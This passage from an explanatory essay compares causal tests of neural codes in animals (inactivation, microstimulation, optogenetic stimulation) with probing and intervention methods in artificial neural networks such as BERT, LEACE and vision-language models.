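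Hou and colleagues also measured choice probability in the field potential. After the injections, it fell from 0.521 to 0.501 in the band from 70 to 150 hertz, but barely changed between 30 and 70 hertz, from 0.526 to 0.521. The lower band must therefore contain a choice signal that does not depend on local spikes and probably arrives from elsewhere. They interpret the signal in the higher band as a causal influence of the neurons on the choice. That conclusion is less secure, because muscimol would also abolish a choice signal that feedback had produced in the neurons' spikes.

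### Why a null result does not prove disuse

Redundancy can hide an area's contribution even when the animal has no time to adapt. Suppose two areas hold equally precise estimates of a stimulus and the brain averages them. Silencing one area raises the threshold by 41 per cent if their noise is independent, but by less than 3 per cent if their noise has a correlation of 0.9. An experimenter would probably miss the smaller change, even though the brain gives each area half the weight in both cases. Silencing both areas together would show that the brain needs at least one of them, but the experimenter first has to guess which areas carry redundant information.

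The size of the inactivation matters as well. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports a null result for judgements of number, although some neurons in that region respond selectively to number. The wording of its title is suitably limited, since a region can take part in a judgement without having a unique role in it.

### Why a deficit does not identify the information used

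Silencing one area disturbs others, which makes an impairment hard to interpret. Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced motor cortex in rats that had learned a sequence of movements, and a brain area called Nif in songbirds. Both interventions severely disrupted the learned behaviour. Yet animals with permanent lesions of the same areas recovered their skills without retraining. In the birds, the sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted the next area in the song pathway, and the song returned as that area's activity recovered. Nif was therefore not essential for producing the song, although temporarily silencing it had made it look essential.

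The fading bias in the LIP results could therefore reflect the recovery of a disturbed downstream area instead of compensation for lost information. Two of Jeurissen and colleagues' findings count against this explanation. Choices between treats did not return to normal, as they should have after a general recovery, and the bias did not return at full strength in each session, as it should have if the disturbance had nothing to do with learning.

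Experimenters can look for such side effects by recording in one area while they silence another. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) did this with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements. When the researchers silenced it, the firing rate that LIP neurons reached before the monkey committed to a choice rose from about 21 to 26 spikes per second. This suggests that the colliculus helps to end the decision once there is enough evidence. From behaviour alone, an experimenter could have mistaken the effect for a loss of evidence about the stimulus.

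Even without side effects, inactivation removes everything an area supplies. Covering an animal's eyes would stop it from telling cats from dogs by sight, but this would not mean that the brain reads those categories from the retina. Control tasks can narrow the possibilities. Jeurissen and colleagues checked that their monkeys could still make accurate eye movements to both sides, which rules out a simple motor problem. But if both heading and speed can be decoded from an area, an experimenter cannot silence only the information about heading, because the same neurons may carry both.

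## Stimulating neurons to test what the brain reads

Adding activity to an area can be more selective than silencing it. If the brain reads heading from the neurons that prefer leftward heading, adding spikes to those neurons should make the animal wrongly answer "left" more often.

De-Wit and colleagues raise a related problem with lesions and standard transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which disturbs the cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the head. Both disrupt firing rates, spike timing and population patterns at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from an impairment which of these carried the information. De-Wit and colleagues contrast these methods with an experiment in which Romei and colleagues varied the frequency of TMS over one area. High frequencies made people respond more to the small parts of a figure, and low frequencies made them respond more to the whole.

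For a linear readout, adding a pattern of spikes Δr changes the estimate of the stimulus by

Δŝ = w·Δr

In the opening example, neuron 2 had a weight of −0.4 in the best readout but a choice correlation of zero. Adding two spikes to neuron 2 would lower the estimate by 0.8° if the brain used that readout, leave it unchanged if the brain ignored neuron 2, and raise it by 1° if the brain gave both neurons a weight of 0.5. Stimulation can therefore reveal a weight that choice correlations do not show, as long as it adds spikes only to the chosen neuron.

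### Electrical pulses in place of motion and touch

Microstimulation uses a weak current from an electrode to excite the cells and fibres around its tip. It cannot target individual neurons, but neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions of motion, so current at one site mostly adds activity for one direction. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) used this in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. They recorded from each site to find its preferred direction, then gave monkeys the moving-dot task described earlier, with a drink for each correct answer (explained in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments). The monkeys chose the site's preferred direction more often when the current was on.

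Researchers express such an effect as an equivalent stimulus, the amount of real motion that would change the choices equally. Suppose a monkey answers "up" and "down" equally often when no dots move together. When researchers apply current to a site whose neurons respond most to upward motion, it gives both answers equally often only if 10 per cent of the dots move down. The current is then equivalent to 10 per cent of the dots moving up. If the current merely disrupted MT, the monkey would make more mistakes in both directions but would still answer "up" and "down" equally often when no dots moved together.

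Stimulation can also show that the brain reads only some of the neurons from which an experimenter could decode a variable. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports on stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging direction. Many MT neurons are tuned to depth as well as direction. In two of the monkeys, current strongly biased the judgements at sites with little depth tuning, but had little or no effect at sites with strong depth tuning. Neurons at both kinds of site preferred particular directions, so a decoder could have used both, but these two monkeys apparently relied on the sites with little depth tuning.

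The brain does read neurons tuned to both depth and direction in other tasks. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a cylinder made of two transparent sheets of dots moving in opposite directions. The direction it seems to rotate depends on which sheet looks nearer. A signal for rightward motion at every depth should not favour either rotation, nor should a signal for nearness regardless of motion. Only a signal combining the two, such as "rightward and near", should favour one. Stimulation shifted the monkeys' reports towards the rotation the neurons preferred, so the brain must have been reading the combination.

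In *Somatosensory discrimination based on cortical microstimulation*, Romo, Hernández and colleagues (1998) had monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. On some trials, the researchers replaced the second vibration with electrical pulses to the primary somatosensory cortex. The monkeys judged whether the second frequency was higher or lower about as well as they did with two real vibrations.

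The results were almost the same when the pulses were irregular but had the same average frequency. This agrees with Luna and colleagues' later conclusion that monkeys use spike counts in this task. Here the researchers directly changed the intervals between pulses, so the agreement cannot be due to thresholds that happened to match.

### Choosing cells with light

Holographic optogenetics lets experimenters stimulate chosen neurons. They give neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shape a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at one cell. Calcium imaging shows how those cells and their neighbours respond.

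Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. They trained mice to discriminate the orientations of gratings, then stimulated groups of V1 neurons that preferred one of those orientations. The mice responded as they did to the corresponding grating. Fewer neurons were needed in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output, than in layers 2 and 3. Stimulating enough neurons also activated many others with similar preferences. This is strong evidence that orientation-selective activity in V1 can guide the choice, but later stages may have read the activity of these other neurons as well as that of the stimulated ones.

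*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) measured how little activity a mouse can detect. The researchers stimulated neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and rewarded mice for licking in response. Imaging showed that only about half of the targeted cells responded, so they counted only those that did. In six mice, detection began at about 14 responding neurons, reached half its maximum at 22 and levelled off at about 37. Each stimulated neuron fired about ten spikes.

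Unlike Marshel and colleagues, Dalgleish and colleagues found that stimulation mainly suppressed the surrounding neurons, and that activating more cells increased this suppression. The number of activated target cells still predicted how often the mice licked, while the amount of suppression barely improved the prediction on held-out data. The two studies may differ because Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells for how well they had taken up the light-sensitive protein, regardless of what touch they responded to. Their experiment therefore shows how sensitive the readout is to extra spikes, but not which information about touch it extracts.

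### Synthetic smells

Researchers can use smell to vary one feature of a neural code at a time. Sensory neurons in the nose that have the same type of receptor send their fibres to the same small clusters, called glomeruli, on the surface of the olfactory bulb. Each odour activates its own set of glomeruli in its own order. The review *Illuminating odors* describes an experiment by Smear and colleagues showing that a mouse can detect the activation of a single receptor type out of about a thousand.

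In *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*, Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020) created artificial smells by shining spots of light on the olfactory bulbs of mice. Each smell was a sequence of six spots, each covering perhaps one to three glomeruli, according to Science News' *How to make a mouse smell a smell that doesn’t actually exist*. The mice learned to lick one of two spouts when they recognised the target sequence. The researchers then replaced spots or changed their timing, and measured how often the mice still recognised the sequence.

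Both the identity of the spots and their timing mattered. But timing could mean the delay from the start of a sniff or the delay between spots, and in recordings the two often change together. If three spots normally come on 20, 60 and 100 milliseconds into a sniff, shifting all three 30 milliseconds later changes their timing relative to the sniff but not the delays between them. Shifting only the last one changes both. Chong and colleagues made changes of this kind and found that the delays between spots mattered, while timing relative to the sniff had very little effect.

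Panzeri and colleagues had warned that a downstream circuit may lack the clock an experimenter uses to measure delays. Researchers had thought the sniff might serve as that clock in the olfactory system. The mice hardly used it in this task, although an experimenter who records breathing can easily decode odours from delays measured relative to the sniff.

Changing the early spots also impaired recognition more than changing the late ones. Chong and colleagues could account for all these effects with a model that compares each new sequence with a stored template and adds up the mismatches, giving more weight to the early spots. Dmitry Rinberg, who led the work, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the study was the first to identify a code by which the brain converts sensory information into perception. That is a strong claim to base on patterns that the mice had learned in the laboratory and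 that probably do not match any real odour.

### Recording from the area that receives the signal

A change in behaviour does not show which area read the added spikes. To find out, experimenters can stimulate one area and record from another that receives its output. In *Alpha and gamma oscillations characterize feedback and feedforward processing* (2014), van Kerkoerle, Self and colleagues did this with V1 and V4 in monkeys. Stimulating V1 produced fast gamma waves in V4, while stimulating V4 produced slower alpha waves in V1. These rhythms were responses in the receiving area, although De-Wit and colleagues, discussed earlier, described them as induced at the stimulated site.

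This difference limits what the experiment can show about codes. It is good evidence that signals travelling up and down the visual system have different effects on the areas that receive them. But V4 could respond to a burst of spikes with gamma waves without reading any information from the rhythm of V1's own activity. Testing whether V4 reads that rhythm would require making V1 fire the same number of spikes in different rhythms and checking whether V4 responds differently.

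Klink (2017) also stimulated a lower or a higher visual area and measured the effect in the other. There is reason to expect the two effects to differ, because connections going up the visual system end mainly in layer 4 of the next area, whereas those coming back down avoid that layer.

The newest holographic microscopes allow the same kind of test with chosen cells. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues stimulated groups of 3 to 20 neurons in a mouse's lateromedial area (LM), a visual area next to V1, while recording thousands of neurons across the visual cortex. A decoder that used only neurons outside LM identified which of two groups had been stimulated with 65 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent.

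They then stimulated V1 neurons that shared a preferred orientation. This time, they trained the decoder on responses to real gratings at four orientations and tested it on the stimulation trials. It chose the matching orientation 31.6 per cent of the time when it used all the recorded neurons and 27.1 per cent when it used only those in areas beyond V1, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The second result was statistically significant across 11 sessions, but amounts to about 21 more correct answers than chance per 1,000 trials.

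So some information about orientation reached the higher areas, in a form similar to the one vision produces. However, the experimenters again used a decoder to extract it, this time from the higher areas. The mice made no judgement about orientation, so the result does not show that the higher areas used the information.

### Animals can learn to report stimulation

An animal may notice that something has happened in its brain and learn which response earns a reward, even if it never normally uses the activity that way. Dalgleish and colleagues first trained their mice to lick when a bright light activated much of the barrel cortex, then gradually dimmed the light before stimulating only small groups of cells. With practice, detection rose from 17 to 28 per cent of trials from one session to the next. The improvement was similar whether the researchers stimulated the same cells or different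 ones, so the mice had apparently learned to notice extra activity in general.

This objection is much weaker against the MT experiments. The monkeys' reward depended on the dots, so they gained nothing by following the current. The answer that the current favoured also changed with the site's preferred direction. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a related experiment in MSTd, in which one site preferred clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Current there pushed a monkey towards "clockwise" when it judged rotation and "right" when it judged movement. A learned habit of giving one answer whenever the current came on could not produce both effects.

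People can also say what they experience during stimulation. In *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) stimulated MT+ in three patients who already had electrodes in their brains, and the patients repeatedly saw illusory motion.

Experimenters can train mice on real stimuli and then test whether they respond to light on the brain as if it were one of those stimuli. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, mice learned to report which side's whiskers had moved. Light on the barrel cortex then made them more likely to report a touch on the opposite side of the body. At a medium power, the probability of reporting that side was 0.23 higher than the probability of reporting the other, compared with 0.02 higher without light. Some mice had learned to lick on the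 side of the touch and others on the opposite side, and the light produced whichever lick their rule required. The light therefore seems to have acted like a touch instead of directly triggering a movement. But it activated a large part of the cortex at once, so the experiment cannot show which pattern of activity the brain reads.

### Patterns the brain may never produce

A population of neurons normally produces only a small fraction of its possible activity patterns. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the neural space in search of the neural code*, argue that the interpretation of a stimulation experiment depends on whether the stimulation produces these natural patterns. An unnatural pattern might affect behaviour through a route the brain doesn't normally use, or have no effect even though the brain normally reads the same neurons.

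A pattern can be unnatural even if every neuron in it fires at an ordinary rate. The distance of a change Δr from the average response, in units of the natural variation, is

d = √(Δrᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δr)

In the opening example, adding two spikes to both neurons changes each by one standard deviation and gives d = 1.05. Natural variation in their responses to a fixed stimulus exceeds this on 57 per cent of trials. Adding two spikes to one neuron and removing two from the other also changes each by one standard deviation, but it gives d = 3.2, which natural variation exceeds on fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

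Artificial activity does seem to behave differently from activity evoked by the senses. Dalgleish and colleagues' mice took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to respond to stimulation, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for whisker touches in other studies. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that sensory patterns may spread more effectively because they fit the cortex's wiring. *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* (Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2022) reports that weak stimulation of monkey V1 masked visual stimuli, so extra spikes in a visual area do not necessarily act as extra signal.

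One response is to combine weak stimulation with a real stimulus, as Salzman and colleagues did, so that most of the activity is natural. Another is to find out what the stimulation looks like to the animal. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* used machine learning to make pictures of what monkeys perceived when light activated about a cubic millimetre of IT. Such pictures could show whether a pattern causes a recognisable change in an object or a distortion that no real object would produce.

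### A design that would meet both objections

Suppose researchers have two hypotheses about how LM reads orientation from V1, with weights w_A and w_B. They could train mice to judge the tilt of faint gratings without stimulation, and record V1 and LM as the mice do the task. They could use the V1 recordings to choose three patterns of extra spikes. One would change the estimate under w_A but not under w_B, another would do the reverse, and the third would change neither. All three should add the same number of spikes to the same number of cells, so that a mouse could not tell them apart by the total. Because light usually adds spikes rather than removing them, the researchers would have to choose cells whose effects cancel under one set of weights. They would discard any pattern with a larger d than natural responses usually have.

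In the test, each pattern would accompany a faint grating on a small, random share of trials. Both answers would be rewarded equally often on these trials, so the mouse would have no reason to learn a response to the stimulation. The researchers should analyse the earliest trials separately, since animals can adapt to a disturbance within a session, as monkeys did when part of LIP was silenced. Before they begin, the researchers can write down the shift that each hypothesis predicts, w·Δr, in degrees of tilt. After the test, they could use gratings alone to teach the mice the opposite response rule. If a pattern acts like a tilt, it should then produce the opposite lick.

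Recording from LM throughout would show whether the pattern that shifts the mouse's choices also changes LM activity as a real tilt does. If the choices shift but LM does not respond, the mouse must be reading V1 through another pathway. If silencing LM on some stimulation trials makes the shift smaller, that would help confirm that the effect passes through LM.

The design cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that make the same predictions for every natural pattern. If two features of V1 activity always change together, any stimulation that changes only one of them is unnatural. Researchers could still use such a pattern to find out which feature LM can respond to, but the mouse may never have encountered it.

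## Decoding versus use in artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. To learn what information a layer holds, machine learning researchers train a decoder, called a probe, on its activations. Ivanova and colleagues trace the method to neuroscience, including Kamitani and Tong's fMRI experiment, and cite papers from 2016 as early uses on artificial networks. Researchers later disputed whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes.

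They recommend choosing a probe to suit the research question. A probe can also work in the opposite direction, as an encoder that predicts the activations from a feature.

| Research question | Type of probe | Limit on its complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can the feature be predicted at all? | Decoder | None |
| Which of two sets of features describes the layer better? | Encoder | None, but the sets should be similarly complex |
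| Which activity should an intervention change? | Either | None |
| Could a later layer extract the feature? | Decoder | Operations that a later layer could perform |
| Has the network organised the feature simply? | Either | As simple as possible |

None of these probes can show on its own that the network uses a feature. The third kind comes closest, because a researcher can use it to work out what to change.

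### Control tasks

A flexible probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

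| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest could have memorised most of its answers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

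Later researchers criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that the layer contains no information about the random labels, which is doubtful because any layer that identifies a word also determines its label. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes considering accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

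Control tasks are still common, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends them. But some newer probes have little capacity to memorise. They use the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts as a direction, then apply it to other data without further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares these directions with random directions as well as with directions from randomised labels.

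Control tasks test how easily a probe can learn meaningless labels, much as Hung and colleagues tried to decode arbitrary groups of pictures from monkey cortex. A highly selective probe, which does much better on the real task than on the control task, may still detect information that no later layer uses.

### Information the task does not need

Researchers can choose an artificial network's training data so that a particular piece of information is useless for its task, whereas neuroscientists can rarely be sure that information is useless to an animal. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They compared these networks with others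 trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

Probes then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where chance was 50 per cent. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8 per cent when tense had been useless and 82.9 per cent when it had not. Results were also similar for classifying the subject or object as singular or plural.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent. Apparently, nothing in the new task made the networks discard the information they started with.

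Networks can also retain information that was never useful. In a simpler task, the answer depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect whether a c had been inserted well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks, which may have had less room for irrelevant information.

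These experiments show that a network can contain decodable information that its task does not require. They are weaker evidence that the network does not use the information, because a network trained only on the past tense might still respond differently to the present tense. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output.

### Removing what a probe finds

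Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They first trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech. For a single direction of weights w, they then replaced the activations x with

x − (w·x / w·w) w

The new activations have w·x = 0 for every word, so the probe no longer works. But another probe might decode the same information from other directions, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe was appreciably more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

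When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94 per cent of the time. Removing information about detailed parts of speech reduced this to 12 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56 per cent. A probe could decode phrase beginnings with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal, although six is too few to rule out a relationship.

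This method removes much more than the intended information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to remove detailed parts of speech from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. The same number of random projections did even more damage, so the researchers could not attribute the loss of accuracy to the removal of parts of speech.

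They also tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves no covariance between the activations and the label, z. This defeats every linear probe at once, because

Cov(w·x, z) = w·Cov(x, z)

and the right-hand side is zero for any weights if Cov(x, z) is zero. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with the result for an equal number of random directions in brackets.

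| Information removed | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

BERT therefore does use this information, but its predictions depend on it much less than the original experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original result for phrase boundaries is probably more reliable, because removing too much information should exaggerate an effect, and the experiment found none. But that result applies only to the last stage of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

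*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, removed broad parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Removal had the greatest effect at layer 11, although probes decode parts of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where removing the information matters most. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, removing parts of speech from every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions made no difference. But LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail, so a later layer could still use information in a nonlinear format.

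### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge of an answer by how well a score ranks candidate answers:

K = correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order / all such pairs

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each and adding the correct answer if it was missing. They scored each answer in several ways. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had processed the question and answer.

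The probe ranked answers better than any output score did for all three models and all four types of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output score's, with differences from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Ranking the answers by probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order, while the probe got all eight right. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

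However, the probe used activations that the model computed after receiving the candidate answer. When the model starts to answer, it has only the question, so the decoded information may not exist yet. Similarly, a person may recognise a name they could not recall. This objection does not apply to the "True" score, which the model also produces after receiving the candidate answer, and the probe still did better than that score. But the probe had been trained on labelled examples of this judgement, whereas the model had only been prompted to make it.

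The probe helped only a little in practice. Choosing the answer it scored highest from the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy reached 32.0 per cent when the researchers added missing correct answers, so a large part of the difficulty was generating a correct answer in the first place.

### Models that do worse than their own visual features

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which converts a picture into features, and a language model, which receives these features and a question. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with direct readouts of their vision encoders. The tasks included judging depth and finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a point in another. The complete models did much worse than the readouts, often close to chance. Mice similarly do worse than decoders of their visual cortex.

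Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Probes on the visual features at every layer were about as accurate as the original encoder, so the information had not been lost. Adjusting the prompt by training extra input vectors helped only a little. When they trained the vision encoder, the language model and the connection between them separately, training the language model helped most, so it could learn to use the features better than it had.

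*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces. Linear probes on one model's visual features explained 83 per cent of the variance in physical slant, yet vision-language models judged slant poorly unless they had been trained on the task. *DepthLM* shows that training on text answers is enough for a standard vision-language model to match specialised vision models at estimating distance. The two obstacles it identifies are working out which pixel a question refers to and allowing for differences between cameras. An experimenter's readout may avoid the first because the experimenter can choose which part of the image it uses.

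Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that a strong language model can make up for weak visual features. They tested three vision-language models by blocking some of the attention connections through which the models combine information. Their probing task concerned the meaning of what was in a picture, which may suit a language model better than geometry does.

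*Encoded but Unused* (2026) uses probes to check whether a model's layers contain the evidence needed for the correct answer, such as an object's colour. By this measure, the evidence was present but not used successfully in 84 per cent of errors by a LLaVA model and 70 per cent by a Qwen model. After allowing for probe mistakes, the paper gives lower bounds of 78 and 61 per cent. These figures depend on what counts as encoded, since a probe may find evidence in a format that the model cannot use. A weak probe may also miss evidence that is there. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) therefore warns that information may still be present when its probes of averaged visual features do no better than probes trained on shuffled answers.

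Interventions provide better evidence about use. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could decode the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they exchanged activations between inputs, only exchanges in late layers shifted the answer. When they progressively blurred the pictures, many answers stayed the same and still earned credit on benchmarks. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, increased accuracy without training by masking the picture to highlight the regions that deep layers attended to, so at least some of the neglected evidence was in a form the models could use.

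Information can also appear too late in a model for the layers that would use it. For example, to name the birthplace of a person in a photograph, a model has to identify the person and then recall the fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues call this a two-hop problem in *Too Late to Recall*. If the model identifies the person only after the layers that normally recall facts, a probe can decode who the person is even though those layers could not use that information.

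### Detecting a feature and steering with it

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers can try to steer a network by adding activity along such a direction. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe representation engineering, a field in which researchers find and edit the activity associated with a concept. But the best direction for detecting a feature can work poorly for steering.

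The two neurons in the opening example show why, if we treat them as units in a network. Their shared variation would then come from other properties of the input instead of noise, but the best decoder would still have weights of 0.5 and −0.4. Suppose a later layer gives both units a weight of 0.5. Adding activity of (0.5, −0.4) changes that layer's result by only 0.05, since the two parts nearly cancel. Adding activity with the same vector length to unit 1 alone, (0.64, 0), changes it by 0.32. Steering with unit 1 is therefore more than six times as effective as steering with the decoder's weights, although unit 1 alone is worse for detection.

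The difference between average activations also points along unit 1 here, because only unit 1 responds to the feature. This direction matches the change that a real input would cause, but it can detect the feature accurately and still fail to steer the network if later layers ignore unit 1.

### Where the parallel with animals holds

Probes are as "informationally greedy" as neural decoders, and interventions on networks have side effects similar to those of interventions on brains. Removing too many directions from BERT's representations damages unrelated abilities, much as silencing one brain area can disturb others, and adding activity can produce unnatural patterns. He et al. compare mixed selectivity in neurons with polysemanticity, the tendency of one artificial unit to respond to several unrelated features.

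Some objections to decoding are weaker for artificial networks. A V2 neuron samples only part of V1, but a unit in a typical network layer can receive all of the previous layer's activations for a given word. It could therefore compute the same weighted sum as a probe, unless the probe averages over many words or parts of a picture. In a feedforward network, signals about a later decision also cannot travel back to the layer under study, although a model that generates text does receive its own earlier words as input.

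Researchers cannot measure choice probability in an artificial network with no random component, because repeating an input gives identical activations. They can vary the input or add noise, but neither reproduces the natural variation that neuroscientists use. However, researchers can record every unit in an artificial network without measurement noise. The network's weights also stay fixed during the test, so it cannot adapt to an intervention as monkeys did when part of LIP was silenced.

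Training can change which information a network uses, as it probably did in the monkeys that stopped needing MT for coarse depth judgements. The evidence can be more direct in networks. Fu and colleagues trained the language model while leaving the vision encoder unchanged, so any improvement had to come from a change in how the language model used the visual features.

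## What access to all the weights adds

To infer the weights a monkey's brain gives to MT neurons, neuroscientists need choice correlations and the noise covariance, Σ, of all the contributing neurons, including those they have not recorded. A researcher studying an artificial network can look up the weights. She can also see every unit's activation, repeat an input and get identical activity, and change any value in the network as often as she likes.

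Because she has every activation, she doesn't have to worry that a signal really comes from a unit she didn't record. She can also estimate Σ, which here is the covariance across inputs instead of repeated trials, from millions of inputs. But she rarely needs Σ to find the readout, because she can read the weights directly. In the earlier example of a brain that sums 100 neurons, choice correlations barely distinguished a neuron the brain read from one it ignored. In an artificial network, the first would have a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.

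Measuring an intervention's effect takes fewer trials when a run can be repeated exactly. Suppose an intervention shifts a response by 0.1, and the response varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. A neuroscientist would need about 800 trials with the intervention and 800 without it to make the shift twice its standard error. In a network with no random component, one run with the intervention and one without it are enough to measure the shift for a given input.

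A network with fixed weights also can't compensate for a removed unit by relearning, but redundancy can still hide the unit's contribution, as it can in a brain. The researcher can remove redundant units together, but a layer of 1,000 units has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so she needs to use the weights to choose which combinations to try.

### A variable that the next layer ignores

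Suppose a layer has three units, and the next layer computes two weighted sums of them, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). These are the rows of its weight matrix, W. For any input, the three units have activations

(a, b + z, b − z)

so the network has written the variable z along the direction (0, 1, −1). A probe that subtracts the third unit from the second gets 2z, and so recovers z perfectly whatever a and b are. But the next layer receives a and (b + z) + (b − z) = 2b. Since z has cancelled out, changing it has no effect on anything that follows.

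Changing a layer's input along a direction n has no effect on its output if Wn = 0, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Such directions must exist whenever the layer computes fewer independent weighted sums than it has inputs. Neuroscientists estimate the equivalent null patterns in the brain from joint recordings of V1 and V2, but we can calculate a layer's null directions exactly from its weights, however little the activity fluctuates.

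If we change the second row to (0, 1, 0.9), the second sum becomes 1.9b + 0.1z, so each unit of z changes it by 0.1. The layer still ignores one direction, (0, 0.9, −1), but the network no longer writes z along that direction.

Whether an effect of 0.1 matters depends on the inputs and the rest of the network, not just on these weights. If b and z vary independently and by the same amount across inputs, z accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the variance in the sum. It accounts for all of the variance if b never changes, and a later weight of 10 would then restore z to full size. If a always equalled b, a later layer could also recover z by subtracting 1.9 times the first sum from the second.

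### Many readers of one stream

Most language models are transformers, in which each word has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention heads bring in information from other words, while the neurons of the feedforward layers process each word separately. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) explains that whatever a component adds carries forward to all later layers, where other components can read it.

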